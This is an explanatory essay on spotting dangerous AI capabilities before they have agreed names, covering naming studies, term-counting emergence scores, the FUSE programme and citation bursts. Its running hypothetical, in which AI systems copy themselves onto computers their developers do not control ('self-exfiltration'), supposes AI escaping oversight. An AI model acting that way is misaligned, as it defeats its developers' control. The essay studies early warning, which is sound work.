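# Detecting dangerous AI capabilities before they have agreed names

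## Early detection and the problem of missing words

Early detection of dangerous AI capabilities means trying to notice them before they become widely known. A dangerous capability is an ability, such as attacking computer networks or automating AI research, that could cause severe harm if people misuse it or lose control of the AI system. Analysts borrow most of their detection methods from two older fields, scientometrics (the statistical study of scientific publications) and information retrieval (the study of how people find documents).

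Many early detection methods rely on an analyst searching a database of papers for a term and tracking how the number of results changes. This works when a capability has an agreed name, but new capabilities often don't have one. Suppose three groups find, within a few months of one another, that an AI system can copy itself onto a computer its developers do not control. One group writes about "self-exfiltration" and another about "autonomous replication". The third group studies software agents and reports the result halfway through a paper on "persistence across sessions". An analyst who searches for any one of these phrases finds one paper and has no reason to suspect that the other two exist. The search works well once everyone uses the same phrase, but by then the finding is no longer new.

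### How rarely two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) made the classic measurements of how much people differ in naming things, reported in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*. They wanted to know why people so often fail when they type words into a computer system. In each of the five domains they studied, two people favoured the same term for the same thing less than 20% of the time.

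The researchers gave people everyday tasks. In one, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for making the corrections an author had marked on a page. In another, 337 university students described common things, such as a lime or a robin, so that someone else could guess them. Thirty homemakers in New Jersey put items from a swap-and-sale list into categories, and 24 cooks, from novices to cookery teachers, chose index words for 188 recipes. The researchers took the main word or phrase from each answer and calculated how often two people chosen at random would have given the same one.

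If a share p₁ of people use one word for a thing, a share p₂ use another, and so on, the chance that two people use the same word is p₁² + p₂² + …. For example, if three people out of ten use one word, two use another and the remaining five each use a word of their own, the chance of agreement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 5 × 0.01, or 18%. The figure for the recipes was also 18%, while for the basic editing operations it was 7%.

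Choosing the search word more carefully helps, but not enough. In the ten-person example, the most popular word matches three people out of ten. In the researchers' data, the best single word for each object matched between 15% and 36% of people's attempts, depending on the domain. Expertise did not help either. Expert cooks who wrote index words for other experts agreed 11% of the time, compared with 32% for novices who wrote for novices. The eight experts used 303 different terms, while the eight novices used 252. Individuals were also inconsistent in their own word choices. The students saw each kind of correction twice and used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases.

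An analyst can search for many words at once. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that in the 1987 experiments, even as many as 20 synonyms for a single command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. The synonyms also created ambiguity, because people use one word for several things. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. A longer list of search terms therefore returns more relevant results but also more irrelevant ones.

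The same thing happens with technical documents. In *Information Retrieval*, Dumais, one of the researchers on the 1987 study, takes nine report titles, five of them about how people work with computers. A search for "human computer interaction" finds three of the five but misses the other two, because their authors wrote about users and systems. Dumais also reports that in controlled tests, searches routinely miss 50–80% of the material known to be relevant.

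This evidence about science is somewhat indirect. The people in the naming experiments worked alone on familiar things, whereas researchers read one another and have reasons to settle on common terms. Brennan's own work examines how people do this. In one study, people in different conversations chose the same terms for the same common object only 10% of the time. Within a conversation, however, pairs of people who had to lay out matching picture cards without seeing each other soon shared a term for each card. When the cards changed so that a plain "dog" or "fish" would do, they still used their longer, established term 46–52% of the time. They were more likely to drop it with a new partner.

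If research groups behave like conversations, which is an extrapolation, each group will settle on its own vocabulary quite early, and these vocabularies will merge only when the groups begin to read each other's work. Until then, an analyst would face several small, consistent vocabularies and need a way to recognize that they describe the same thing.

### The life of a topic

An emerging topic here means a line of research that is new, coherent and growing fast, and whose importance is still uncertain. This condenses a definition from *What Is an Emerging Technology?* by Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015). They reviewed the social-science literature on emerging technologies and found a core of only twelve studies that helped to define the term. Those studies disagreed about what mattered. Nine mentioned impact, three mentioned growth and two mentioned novelty. Rotolo and colleagues combined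 the features these studies mentioned into five attributes.

- **Radical novelty**: the technology does a job on a different basic principle from whatever did it before. An old technology can qualify in a new setting. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, and was radically new again when it carried messages to lighthouses.
- **Relatively fast growth**: papers, funding, people or products increase quickly in comparison with other technologies in the same field.
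- **Coherence**: the work has separated from its parent fields to some degree, and it holds together over time.
- **Prominent impact**: the technology could considerably change the economy or society, or perhaps only one corner of it, such as the diagnosis of a single disease.
- **Uncertainty and ambiguity**: people cannot put probabilities on the outcomes they foresee, and there are outcomes they do not foresee at all.

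These attributes do not all appear at once, which matters for detection. Rotolo and colleagues argue that before a technology emerges, its novelty is already high, but its growth is slow or has not begun. Coherence is also low, because several communities are working on something whose boundaries nobody has defined. During emergence, growth and coherence rise while novelty starts to fade. They draw these changes as S-shaped curves that they call "stylised", so the curves illustrate an argument and are not measurements.

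Still, if the picture is roughly right, someone looking for a technology before it emerges can rely on little except its novelty, which is hard to detect in publication data as it happens. Citation and word patterns can show novelty very well once an analyst has years of data to map. Rotolo and colleagues consider papers and patents "of limited use" for judging whether a current technology is radically new. They recommend news articles, editorials and reviews, in which participants explain why they think something is new.

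*Early Detection of Research Trends* (Salatino, 2018) divides the life of a research topic into three stages. In the embryonic stage, researchers from different fields have begun to work together on a set of problems, but no community has settled on a name. In the early stage, a fairly small group agrees on some basic theories and a label, which a limited number of papers use. In the recognised stage, many researchers work on the topic and many papers use its label.

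Salatino's example is the Semantic Web, a project to make the content of web pages usable by machines. Before 2001 it was an idea that drew together people from artificial intelligence, knowledge representation and research on the World Wide Web. Salatino dates the topic from 2001 because the scientific community took up the name only after an article in *Scientific American* that year. The topic then gained followers, and by about 2005 it had more than 1,500 papers a year. The name had already appeared in a book in 1999, which shows that a label can exist for two years and still be almost useless as a search term.

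Most detectors work only from a topic's early stage onward because they look for labels that become more popular over a window of time, typically two to four years. They have nothing to count before a topic has a label, and too little to count until the label has been in use for part of the window. Salatino calls this interval a blind spot and built a system, Augur, that looks during this period for established fields whose researchers have begun to collaborate more.

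Kuhn, the historian of science, suggested that topics exist in an early form before anyone recognises them, and the Semantic Web fits that account well. Some AI capabilities may not fit it, because a laboratory could discover a new ability by chance while testing a newly trained model, without several fields having drawn together in the years before.

### Novelty, growth and danger

Danger is not among the five attributes. Prominent impact comes closest, but several of the definitions that Rotolo and colleagues collected treat impact as economic promise, such as new industries or benefits for many sectors. How dangerous a capability is depends on the severity of the harm that a person could do with it, or that the system could do outside human control. That severity depends on how reliably the system performs, how much skill a user has to add and what defences exist. A count of publications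 gives almost no information about these factors.

Novelty, growth and danger can each occur without the others. A model that composes music in a tuning nobody has used before has a new but harmless ability. Research on recommending films can grow quickly for years without giving anyone cause for alarm. Software that imitates a particular person's voice builds on a long history of speech synthesis, yet it gives fraudsters a new tool. A method for finding flaws in software might be both new and dangerous when only one paper describes it, and no more papers might follow because the people who understand the method best decide to stop publishing. A detector based on growth would pick out the film research and miss the method for finding flaws. Warning of danger therefore requires a separate judgement about harm, however good the method for noticing what is new or growing.

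### Scoring a detector

Every detection method makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm about something that turns out not to be the event sought, and a miss is a sought event for which the detector gave no alarm in time. Suppose a detector screens 100,000 topics, of which 20 turn out to be real events. It raises 30 alarms, of which 10 are correct and 20 are false positives, and it misses the other 10 events. The usual measures are then as follows.

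| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct alarms ÷ all alarms | 10 ÷ 30 = one third |
| Recall | correct alarms ÷ all real events | 10 ÷ 20 = one half |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all real events, or 1 − recall | 10 ÷ 20 = one half |
| Base rate | real events ÷ everything screened | 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02% |
| Critical success index | correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false positives + misses) | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

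The critical success index comes from weather forecasting. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, applied it to science, following a benchmark from FUSE, a US intelligence research programme on the early detection of new technology. Forecasters who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss roughly half of all major storms. Those rates give an index of 25%, as in the example, and Klavans and colleagues adopted that figure as the threshold for forecasts of exceptional growth in a research area three years ahead. The threshold is a convention. The comparison with storms is easy for potential users to understand, which is a good reason to choose it, but it doesn't show that a 25% index is good enough for a warning about a dangerous capability.

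The index leaves out the topics for which the detector correctly raised no alarm, which is sensible when events are rare. In the example, the detector is right about 99,970 of the 100,000 topics, an accuracy of 99.97%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless and would score zero on the index, but it would be right about 99,980 topics, a higher accuracy.

Precision and recall determine the index by the formula 1/index = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. In the example this is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the index is one quarter. The index can never exceed the lower of the two, and it weights false positives and misses equally. A detector with 10 correct alarms, 30 false positives and no misses scores 25%, and so does one with 10 correct alarms, no false positives and 30 misses. If a false positive takes up an expert's afternoon and a miss leaves a hospital network open to attack, the detector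 with no misses is clearly better. Precision and recall are therefore worth reporting separately even when the index is available.

Recall is harder to establish than precision. Reviewers can check precision by examining the detector's alarms, but to check recall they need a list of all the real events, including those the detector missed. For topics without names, they can compile that list only after people have named them.

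Unlike these measures, lead time shows whether an alarm came early enough to be useful. It is the time between the alarm and the moment the development becomes widely known, so it depends heavily on which moment the evaluator picks. An alarm about the Semantic Web in 1999 would have had a lead time of two years if the end point was the 2001 article, and about six years if it was when the topic matured. Two detectors' lead times can be compared only if their evaluators used the same end point.

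The phrase "false positive rate" has two meanings. It can mean the share of alarms that are wrong, which in the example is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Klavans and colleagues use it this way when describing storm forecasts. In medical testing it usually means the share of non-events that the test flags, which in the example is 20 out of 99,980, or 0.02%. The same detector can look very poor or nearly perfect, depending on the definition. Here the phrase means the share of alarms that are wrong, unless otherwise stated.

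## Counting new terms: tech mining

Tech mining means extracting signs of technological change from large collections of papers and patents, mainly by analysing their terms. Analysts who work this way accept that a new capability has no agreed name at first. But they argue that researchers who write about it will soon have to call it something, and that a computer can pick out an unfamiliar phrase before anyone thinks to search for it.

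Even a provisional label may be enough to detect a new topic. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, gives the example of sofosbuvir, a drug that cured more than 90% of hepatitis C patients in its main trials. In July 2011, PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, had only eight records on the drug, all using its code name, PSI-7977. Gracia's detector, using only the literature available at each date, places the start of the topic's rise in that month, 29 months before US regulators approved the drug. Other ways of dating the rise shorten the lead to as little as seven months. Gracia chose the case for its fame and has not published how the detector works, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

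Counting a phrase takes little computing time, even across millions of abstracts, so an analyst can follow every phrase in a field instead of a chosen few. When a program flags a phrase, anyone with access to the database can check the result by repeating the count and reading the papers behind it, which is not possible with an expert's hunch.

### The FUSE programme

From 2011 to 2017, IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, tested these ideas on a large scale in a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), which supported four research teams. The programme's central hypothesis, according to IARPA's *FUSE*, was that technical emergence leaves "discernible traces" in public papers and patents.

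The founding manager set out the programme's aims for prospective bidders in June 2010. Murdick (2010), in *FUSE*, wrote that experts needed months to assess a single technical area and left no systematic record of how they had reached their conclusions. Murdick wanted software that could assess every technical area in the world's literature within 24 hours, repeat this each month and give analysts a ranked list with the evidence for each entry. The target for the end of the second phase was for experts to rate more than 80% of the top entries as high priorities for review. The plan defined a technical area as at least 100 related documents, so the programme was designed to look for work that had already produced many documents.

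The programme's scope narrowed. On an early page, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, IARPA promised to rank groups of related documents in English and at least two other languages. On the later page, it promised to rank technical terms in English and Chinese. The change from documents to terms matters here because only a group of documents can include papers that use different words for the same thing.

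Murdick later co-wrote the 2020 study that took its 25% threshold from FUSE. In it, Klavans and colleagues report that the programme's main challenge was finding a defensible way to measure success. The programme tried ranking groups of documents and comparing the order with expert opinion. It also tried ranking terms and comparing the order with how often people used them later. The teams scored these rankings with several versions of precision, recall and the false positive rate, with rank correlations, and with a measure of percentage error.

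Some of the problems were technical. Growth rates exaggerated the importance of rare terms. A term that goes from one paper to four has grown by 300%, while one that goes from 1,000 papers to 1,500 has grown by only 50%. Results also depended on where the teams drew the line between emerging and not emerging. And the data they used to train their systems included information from the future. This can easily happen in testing too. For example, a detector tested on the literature of 2005 with a list of terms compiled in 2012 has help that nobody had in 2005, because the list contains the names that later caught on.

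After consulting potential users, the programme settled on the rule of thumb that a system would have "minimal analytic value" if a third of its top-ranked terms were prominent at the chosen future date, and if those top-ranked terms included half of all the terms that became prominent. These are the same rates as in the comparison with storm forecasts. They are lower than the 80% target of 2010, but that target measured whether an expert would find an entry worth a look, not whether a forecast came true.

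At least one team did better than the benchmark. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that BAE Systems, a defence company, built for FUSE. It calculated more than 200 indicators for terms in patents, such as how many inventors used a term and whether it appeared in the legal claims. A statistical model then forecast which terms would see a significant increase in use three years later. For Chinese patents, precision was 61% and recall 47%, which gives a critical success index of 36%. For English patents, recall was 49%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, and the team suspected that it was higher for Chinese patents because a larger share of their terms became prominent.

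More importantly, the best single predictors of future growth in a term's use were measures of its recent use, with rank correlations of around 0.5. Once the team allowed for past use, no other indicator they tested had a correlation above 0.2. This approach works well for a term whose use is already growing and badly for one whose use is not. With data up to 2007, the model forecast the strongest growth among ten computing terms for "RFID antenna", and no growth by 2010 for "quantum computing", because the term had rarely appeared in patents. Yet more inventors had described "quantum computing" as an invention than any of the other nine, a sign of novelty that carried little weight in a forecast of how often people would use the term.

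### How the emergence score works

Some FUSE participants later built a simpler tool that needs only the abstracts from an ordinary database search. Carley, Newman and colleagues introduced it in *An indicator of technical emergence* (2018). *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players* (2018), by Porter, Garner and colleagues, gives the full procedure.

The analyst downloads ten years of abstracts from one field, such as big data. The search query requires a name for the field, but not for the new topics within it. Software then extracts the noun phrases from the titles and abstracts. The big data set contained 197,960 of them. Removing those that occurred only once, including any phrase that an author had coined and used a single time, left 31,348. Lists of synonyms and a routine that merges near-identical spellings reduced the number to 22,474. The software also removes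 786 common words and counts a short phrase whenever it occurs inside a longer one, and the analyst deletes the most frequent noise by hand. This left 22,425 terms.

Next, the program treats the first three years as a base period and the other seven as an active period, and applies a series of tests. Liu and Porter (2020) later revised some of these tests in *A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*.

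| Test | Porter and colleagues | Liu and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The term appears in at least 3 different years and at least 7 records | At least 3 different years, and at least 7 records in the active period |
| Novelty | Fewer than 15% of base-period records contain it | Same |
| Growth | At least twice as many records contain it in the active period as in the base period | Its ratio of active to base records is at least 1.5 times the ratio for the whole field |
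| Community | More than one author uses it, and they do not share all the same papers | More than one organisation uses it |
| Scope | No test | No more than about a tenth of the field's records contain it |

The original growth test can pass a term that has not grown, because the active period is more than twice as long as the base period. A term that appears in exactly ten papers every year has 70 records in the active period and 30 in the base period, and the resulting ratio of 2.3 is enough to pass. The revised test corrects this and also allows for the growth of the field. For example, research on dye-sensitised solar cells produced 9.4 times as many papers in the active period as in the base period, so a term in that field now needs a ratio of about 14.

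Terms that pass the tests receive a score. Let *n₁* to *n₇* be the number of records that contain the term in each of the seven active years, and *N₁* to *N₇* the total number of records in the field. The score has three components:

- **Active trend** = (n₅ + n₆ + n₇) ÷ (√N₅ + √N₆ + √N₇) − (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) ÷ (√N₁ + √N₂ + √N₃)
- **Recent trend** = 10 × [(n₆ + n₇) ÷ (√N₆ + √N₇) − (n₄ + n₅) ÷ (√N₄ + √N₅)]
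- **Slope** = 10 × (n₇ ÷ √N₇ − n₄ ÷ √N₄) ÷ 3

The emergence score is twice the active trend plus the other two. A term counts as emergent if it scores at least 1.77, the square root of pi. This number has no theoretical basis. Porter and colleagues wanted a cut-off between 1.5 and 2, and chose this one after comparing results across their test fields. Only 36 of the 26,093 terms in their final big data set reached it.

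A term can qualify early under this formula. Suppose a field publishes 400 papers a year and a new term appears in one paper in the fifth active year, two in the sixth and four in the seventh. The active trend is 7 ÷ 60, or 0.12. The recent trend is 10 × (6 ÷ 40 − 1 ÷ 40), or 1.25, and the slope is 10 × (4 ÷ 20) ÷ 3, or 0.67. The score is 2.15, so the term qualifies at the end of its third year with seven papers, the minimum the persistence test allows.

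In a larger field, the same term would need many more papers to reach 1.77. If usage again doubles each year, it would need about 29 papers over the three years in a field of 10,000 papers a year, and about 90 in a field of 100,000. An analyst could reduce the number needed by searching a narrower field, but would then have to guess where the new capability will appear. Publication and indexing delays add to the three years. Porter and colleagues warn that the latest year of data is often incomplete, and that year affects the score most.

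This places the method in what Salatino calls the early stage of a topic, after a label has come into use. Its developers acknowledge that they are "probably tracking prominence rather than emergence of ideas".

### Whether flagged terms stay active

The developers tested the score by counting how often terms appeared in the three years after the ten they had analysed. In the first test, terms with high scores appeared in far more papers than terms with low scores. In the big data set, terms that scored above 2 appeared in an average of 209 records, compared with 16 for terms that scored below zero.

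That result is less impressive than it sounds because the high-scoring terms were already much more common. The changes over time, calculated here from Porter and colleagues' averages, are less striking.

| Field | Terms scoring below 0: records per term, before and after | Terms scoring above 2: records per term, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | 10.7 → 16.0 (up 50%) | 120.9 → 208.7 (up 73%) |
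| Non-linear programming | 3.5 → 4.7 (up 34%) | 13.8 → 15.8 (up 14%) |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 14.5 → 37.1 (up 156%) | 48.2 → 149.7 (up 211%) |

The flagged terms grew somewhat faster than the others in the two fast-growing fields, big data and solar cells, but more slowly in non-linear programming, a slow-growing branch of applied mathematics. In big data and non-linear programming, more than half of the gap between the two groups after three years had been there from the beginning, compared with only about 30% in solar cells.

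Liu and Porter ran a more demanding test on the 865 terms that their revised method flagged in non-linear programming, drug delivery by nanoparticles, and dye-sensitised solar cells. All but one were still in use three years later. In non-linear programming, 57% of the terms appeared in more records than before, compared with 93% in drug delivery and 83% in solar cells. However, the number of papers in the last two fields was rising quickly, so most terms there would probably have appeared in more records whatever their score. The share of terms that appeared in a larger proportion of their field's records was 39%, 57% and 53% respectively.

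If an alarm counts as correct when its topic gained ground within its field, precision was therefore about 55% across the three fields combined. Liu and Porter do not report what share of the terms that the method passed over also gained ground, so it is hard to tell how much the score contributed. They concede that extrapolating the growth of each term would probably pick out much the same topics. They also did not measure recall, so the miss rate is unknown.

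A detector's success rate should be compared with that of random selection. Gracia tracked topics in PubMed and found that only 1.4% of them tripled their yearly number of records and reached 100 within three years. At that rate, 120 topics picked at random would include about two successes. A fairer baseline for the detector's final ranking is a random draw of 120 from the detector's own shortlist, which would include about 27. The detector's 120 picks included 85, or 71%. This figure may be optimistic because Gracia developed the detector with the outcomes known. The first real test will come in 2029, when Gracia opens a set of forecasts sealed in advance. In a September 2026 survey of public sources, Gracia found no commercial provider or public foresight programme that had published any assessment of its own past lists.

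### A contest between methods

The closest thing to an open trial of term-based methods took place in 2019, when the VPInstitute, an organisation that promotes tech mining, invited teams to predict which research topics in a field would become highly active. Porter, Chiavetta and Newman (2020) report in *Measuring tech emergence* that 13 teams took part, using at least 19 methods between them. Each team received ten years of abstracts on synthetic biology, which applies engineering principles to living things, and had nine days to make predictions for the next two years.

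Under the rules in VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence CONTEST*, each team submitted a ranked list of about ten terms, or up to ten topics with the search terms that defined them. The judges counted the records containing each term in the last two years of the data and in the following two years, then divided the later count by the earlier one. A high ratio helped, and so did a large number of records, because a rise from one paper to five is weak evidence about a field. To choose the winner, the judges also considered how useful the terms were and how good they thought the method was. A team led by Jin Mao of Wuhan University came first, and one led by Shuo Xu of Beijing University of Technology came second.

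The published results are less informative than the design. VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence* says that the judges compared each list with a file of the terms that had grown fastest, and that several entrants "performed rather well", but its announcement of the results gives no hit rates. Hit rates would in any case have measured precision only at the very top of a ranking, because a team that names ten terms can choose the ten it is surest of and miss hundreds of others without penalty. The rules also required terms that the judges could count, and the organisers warned that methods that group whole documents would probably not produce them, so a team could hardly have won by finding a topic that researchers had not yet named.

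Liang, Mao and colleagues (2021) later treated growth and novelty as separate problems in *Combining deep neural network and bibliometric indicator for emerging research topic prediction*. Their method first forecasts how popular each candidate topic will become and then selects the novel ones. This at least prevents a large, familiar topic from being selected on popularity alone.

More complicated methods do not always give better early warning. *Evaluating technological emergence using text analytics* (Ranaei, Suominen and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods on the literature about light-emitting diodes and flash memory, two technologies with well-documented histories. The simplest method tracked yearly changes in the weight of individual terms, where a term weighs more if it is frequent in some documents but rare in the rest. The second was the emergence score. The third was a topic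 model, which treats each document as a mixture of themes and each theme as a set of words that tend to occur together.

Counting terms revealed the most detailed patterns. The emergence score gave a steadier picture, because it waits for some coherence and stability before it responds. The topic model was good for mapping how themes related to one another, but had difficulty with small, rapid shifts. Ranaei and colleagues judged the results against the known history of each technology and did not set out to rank the methods, so there are no error rates to compare. Still, a small, rapid shift is just what the first papers on a new capability would look like, which counts in favour of the simplest method despite all the noise it brings with it. (Newer topic models that compare meaning through embeddings are a different matter.)

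### Where term counts go wrong

Many false positives are phrases that do not name a topic. The ten highest-scoring terms that Porter and colleagues found in non-linear programming included "novel approach" and "model results". After Liu and Porter revised the method, "consideration" and "proposed algorithm" were in the top ten. Short, general words are a particular problem. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) points out that a short word shared by many longer phrases is more likely to score highly. It also argues that scores based on growth cannot separate an emerging topic from a hot one, which emerged some time ago and is still growing. To separate them, it requires a low number of papers in the first years, followed by accelerating growth.

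Language models have made the problem of empty phrases worse. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, and compared how often each word appeared in 2024 with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. "Delves" was more than 25 times as frequent as expected. The words that surged during the COVID-19 pandemic were mostly about the disease and its effects, while those that surged in 2024 were mostly stylistic, many of them verbs and adjectives that chatbots favour. From the size of the excess, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

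A fashionable word can produce the same signal as a new technology. An algorithm that detects sudden rises in the frequency of any word, such as Kleinberg's burst algorithm, would flag "delves" at once. The emergence score is partly protected because it uses only noun phrases, which excludes verbs. But a phrase such as "intricate interplay" could still pass every test, because it would be rare in the base period, common in the last few years, and used by hundreds of organisations.

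A good defence would be to check whether a phrase is growing quickly in one field or everywhere. Liu and Porter once used a similar filter, which compared each field with a random sample of scientific papers and removed phrases that were more common in the sample, such as "shed light" and "take advantage". They dropped it in January 2020 because it depended on having a representative sample from outside the field. A version that compared growth instead of frequency would catch most of the phrases that language models have spread across science, but not those that models overuse only when writing about a particular subject.

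Relabelling is harder to deal with, because the phrase does name a real topic. When a label becomes fashionable, researchers have reason to attach it to work they were already doing. In the big data set, "big data" itself scored highest, at 46.7, and the next term, "data analytics", scored 8.6. Some of that growth was new work, and some was presumably older research on databases and statistics under a more fashionable name. Counting the label cannot separate the two. The tests for persistence and community do not help either, since a successful fashion lasts for years and spreads to many organisations.

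Other errors come from the query used to define the field. *Synthetic biology* (2014) found that the name of the field and closely related terms occurred only 28 times as topic keywords between 2000 and 2013. Researchers were more likely to use terms such as "protein engineering" and "metabolic engineering". An analyst who searched only for the name would have missed much of the field.

Defenders of tech mining reply that nobody should search for the name alone. *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology* starts from a core set of papers, extracts keywords from them, refines the list and adds everything from journals dedicated to the field. Porter and colleagues' query for big data likewise combines core terms, a longer list of related terms, specialised journals and an analysis of cited references. This approach suits a field that already has core papers and journals. The process also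 needs repeating, because a keyword list reflects the vocabulary in use when it was compiled, and the newest work is the most likely to use words that are not on it.

The most serious source of misses is several groups using different terms for the same thing, as the naming experiments would predict. Suppose the three groups in the earlier example of self-copying AI systems have each published four papers under their own term. Twelve papers are easily enough to pass the persistence test, but no single term reaches the minimum of seven, so the method would raise no alarm.

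The standard reply is to merge synonyms before counting. The cleaning steps catch many variants but not all of them, even in easy cases. In Liu and Porter's test of the earlier method, the ten highest-scoring terms for dye-sensitised solar cells included the technology's full name, its abbreviation and a slight variant of the name as separate terms. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in cleaning decide which variants qualify and that the resulting lists are "somewhat fragile". The fragility has limits, though, since the earlier method had already flagged 750 of the 865 terms that Liu and Porter's revised method picked out.

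Porter and colleagues also add up the use of all high-scoring terms by each organisation, author or country, so that a mistake about one term matters less. They trust these totals more than the individual terms. An analyst can use the totals to choose which laboratories to watch, but not to learn what those laboratories have found. The totals also leave out work that a laboratory describes in terms that only it uses.

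Merging variants of a term works best when they look alike. Software can match "dye-sensitized" with "dye sensitised" by comparing letters, but "autonomous replication" and "self-exfiltration" have no word in common. Someone has to read the papers that use each term and realise that they describe the same ability before a list of synonyms can join them.

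## Following citations: bursts and research clusters

Researchers often identify related work themselves and list it in their references. They can agree on which earlier work their subject builds on even when they disagree about what to call it. For example, a group that writes about "self-exfiltration" and another that writes about "autonomous replication" may never adopt each other's term, yet both may cite the same earlier papers on computer worms and software agents. If they do, a program can group their papers by these shared citations without comparing the wording.

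The idea of finding research communities through citations goes back to Kuhn, who saw science as communities of perhaps a hundred people who share a problem. As Klavans and colleagues recount, he suggested identifying them through conferences, drafts that circulate before publication, personal contacts and "linkages among citations". Only citations are in large databases, and they are an imperfect record. Murdick and Klavans (2026), in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, warn that authors also cite papers out of ceremony, to criticise them or to inflate citation counts. Still, citations should help track research that has been relabelled, because a project's references tend to show what earlier work it grew out of.

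### Bursts of citations

The simplest way to use citations is to watch for single papers that suddenly attract more of them. Citations arrive irregularly, so a simple threshold would raise a false alarm whenever a paper happened to get many in one month. Jon Kleinberg published the standard solution in 2002, in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*. He designed the method for e-mail and other streams of text, but it works for anything people can count over time.

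In its two-state form, the model assumes that a paper is always either in a usual state, with citation rate p₀, or in a burst state, with a higher rate p₁. An analyst divides time into *n* batches, such as months. Suppose that a month's new publications contain *d* references, of which *r* are to the paper in question. The cost of choosing a state with rate *p* for that month is

−ln[C(d, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʳ]

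where C(d, r) is the number of ways to pick *r* items out of *d*. The expression in square brackets is the probability of exactly *r* citations at that rate, so the cost is low when the rate fits the month well. Moving from the usual state to the burst state costs a further γ × ln n, where γ is a setting that analysts often leave at 1. Moving back is free. The program then looks for the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. Binder, in *Package {bursts}*, a version of the method for events with exact times, describes this as a balance between the cost of switching and the probability of the observed timing. *BURST DETECTION*, a Python package for batched data, gives the answer as a row of 0s and 1s.

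For example, suppose a paper usually receives 0.2% of the references in its field, and the burst rate is twice that, 0.4%. The analyst has 24 monthly batches of 1,000 references, so two citations a month are normal and a switch to the burst state costs ln 24, or 3.178. One month, the paper receives six citations. The burst state fits that month better than the usual state, and choosing it saves

6 × ln(0.004 ÷ 0.002) + 994 × ln(0.996 ÷ 0.998) = 4.159 − 1.994 = 2.165

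This is less than 3.178, so the program attributes the month's citations to chance. If the next month also brings six citations, the total saving is 4.330, which is more than 3.178, and the program marks both months as a burst. The two months don't have to be adjacent. One normal month between them would reduce the saving to 3.71, which is still enough for a burst, but two would reduce it to about 3.10, which is too little.

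A single month would need eight citations to count as a burst by itself. New papers need fewer, because the model normally uses a paper's average citation rate over the whole period as its baseline. If nobody had cited a paper for 23 months, five citations in the 24th would be enough. This sensitivity is useful for early detection, but five citations could easily come from one laboratory whose members cite each other.

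Chaomei Chen, an information scientist, built burst detection into CiteSpace, a free program for mapping a research literature. The analyst downloads records on a field, and CiteSpace lists the cited papers with the strongest bursts and the years each burst began and ended. It also maps which papers authors cite together. A single bursting paper may only have become a standard reference, or may be attracting many critics, so several bursting papers in the same part of the map are better evidence of a new topic.

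The download still begins with a search query, so CiteSpace depends partly on vocabulary. But the reference lists bring in older papers that the query would have missed. Time is a harder constraint, because a burst cannot begin until other researchers have read a paper, finished some work of their own and made it public.

### Grouping papers by their links

Bursts flag one paper at a time. To find a topic, a program has to group papers, which it can do using three kinds of citation link.

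- **Direct citation** links two papers when one cites the other.
- **Co-citation** links two papers when later papers cite both of them.
- **Bibliographic coupling** links two papers when both cite the same earlier work.

The choice of linking method matters most for new work. Suppose a paper on self-exfiltration and a paper on autonomous replication appear in the same month, and both cite an older paper on computer worms. Bibliographic coupling connects the two new papers immediately. Direct citation connects each of them to the older paper, which may be enough for a program to put all three in one group. Co-citation leaves the new papers unconnected until somebody who has already noticed that they belong together cites both.

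Co-citation is one of the oldest ways to look for active research. Analysts find small sets of well-cited papers that later authors keep citing together, and call each set, along with the recent papers that cite it, a research front. A front shows what a community currently treats as its foundations, but no such community exists yet for an ability that three groups have just found independently.

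Once it has the links, a program divides the network into research clusters. It usually looks for a division with high modularity, in which papers cite others in their own cluster much more often than they would if clusters were assigned at random. The Leiden algorithm, which most recent systems use, tries many divisions and keeps a good one.

Klavans and colleagues chose direct citation partly because it had done well in comparisons of accuracy and partly because it produces a manageable number of links. One of their models used about a billion citation links, while the other two methods would have produced hundreds of billions for a complete database.

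Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, checked how well clusters of this kind match topics that researchers recognise. They used 1.6 million review articles, which they defined as articles with over 100 references, because a review is usually meant to cover one coherent topic. On average, 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. That is far more than chance would produce with so many clusters, but it leaves about three-quarters of the references elsewhere. Part of the reason may be that a review with so many references covers more ground than a cluster of a few hundred papers.

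### Forecasting exceptional growth

Klavans and colleagues ran the largest test of citation clusters as an early warning. They divided tens of millions of papers from the Scopus database into about 100,000 clusters and tried to forecast which would grow exceptionally over the next three years. They did this twice, once with clusters built from papers up to 2012 and once with clusters built from papers up to 2018.

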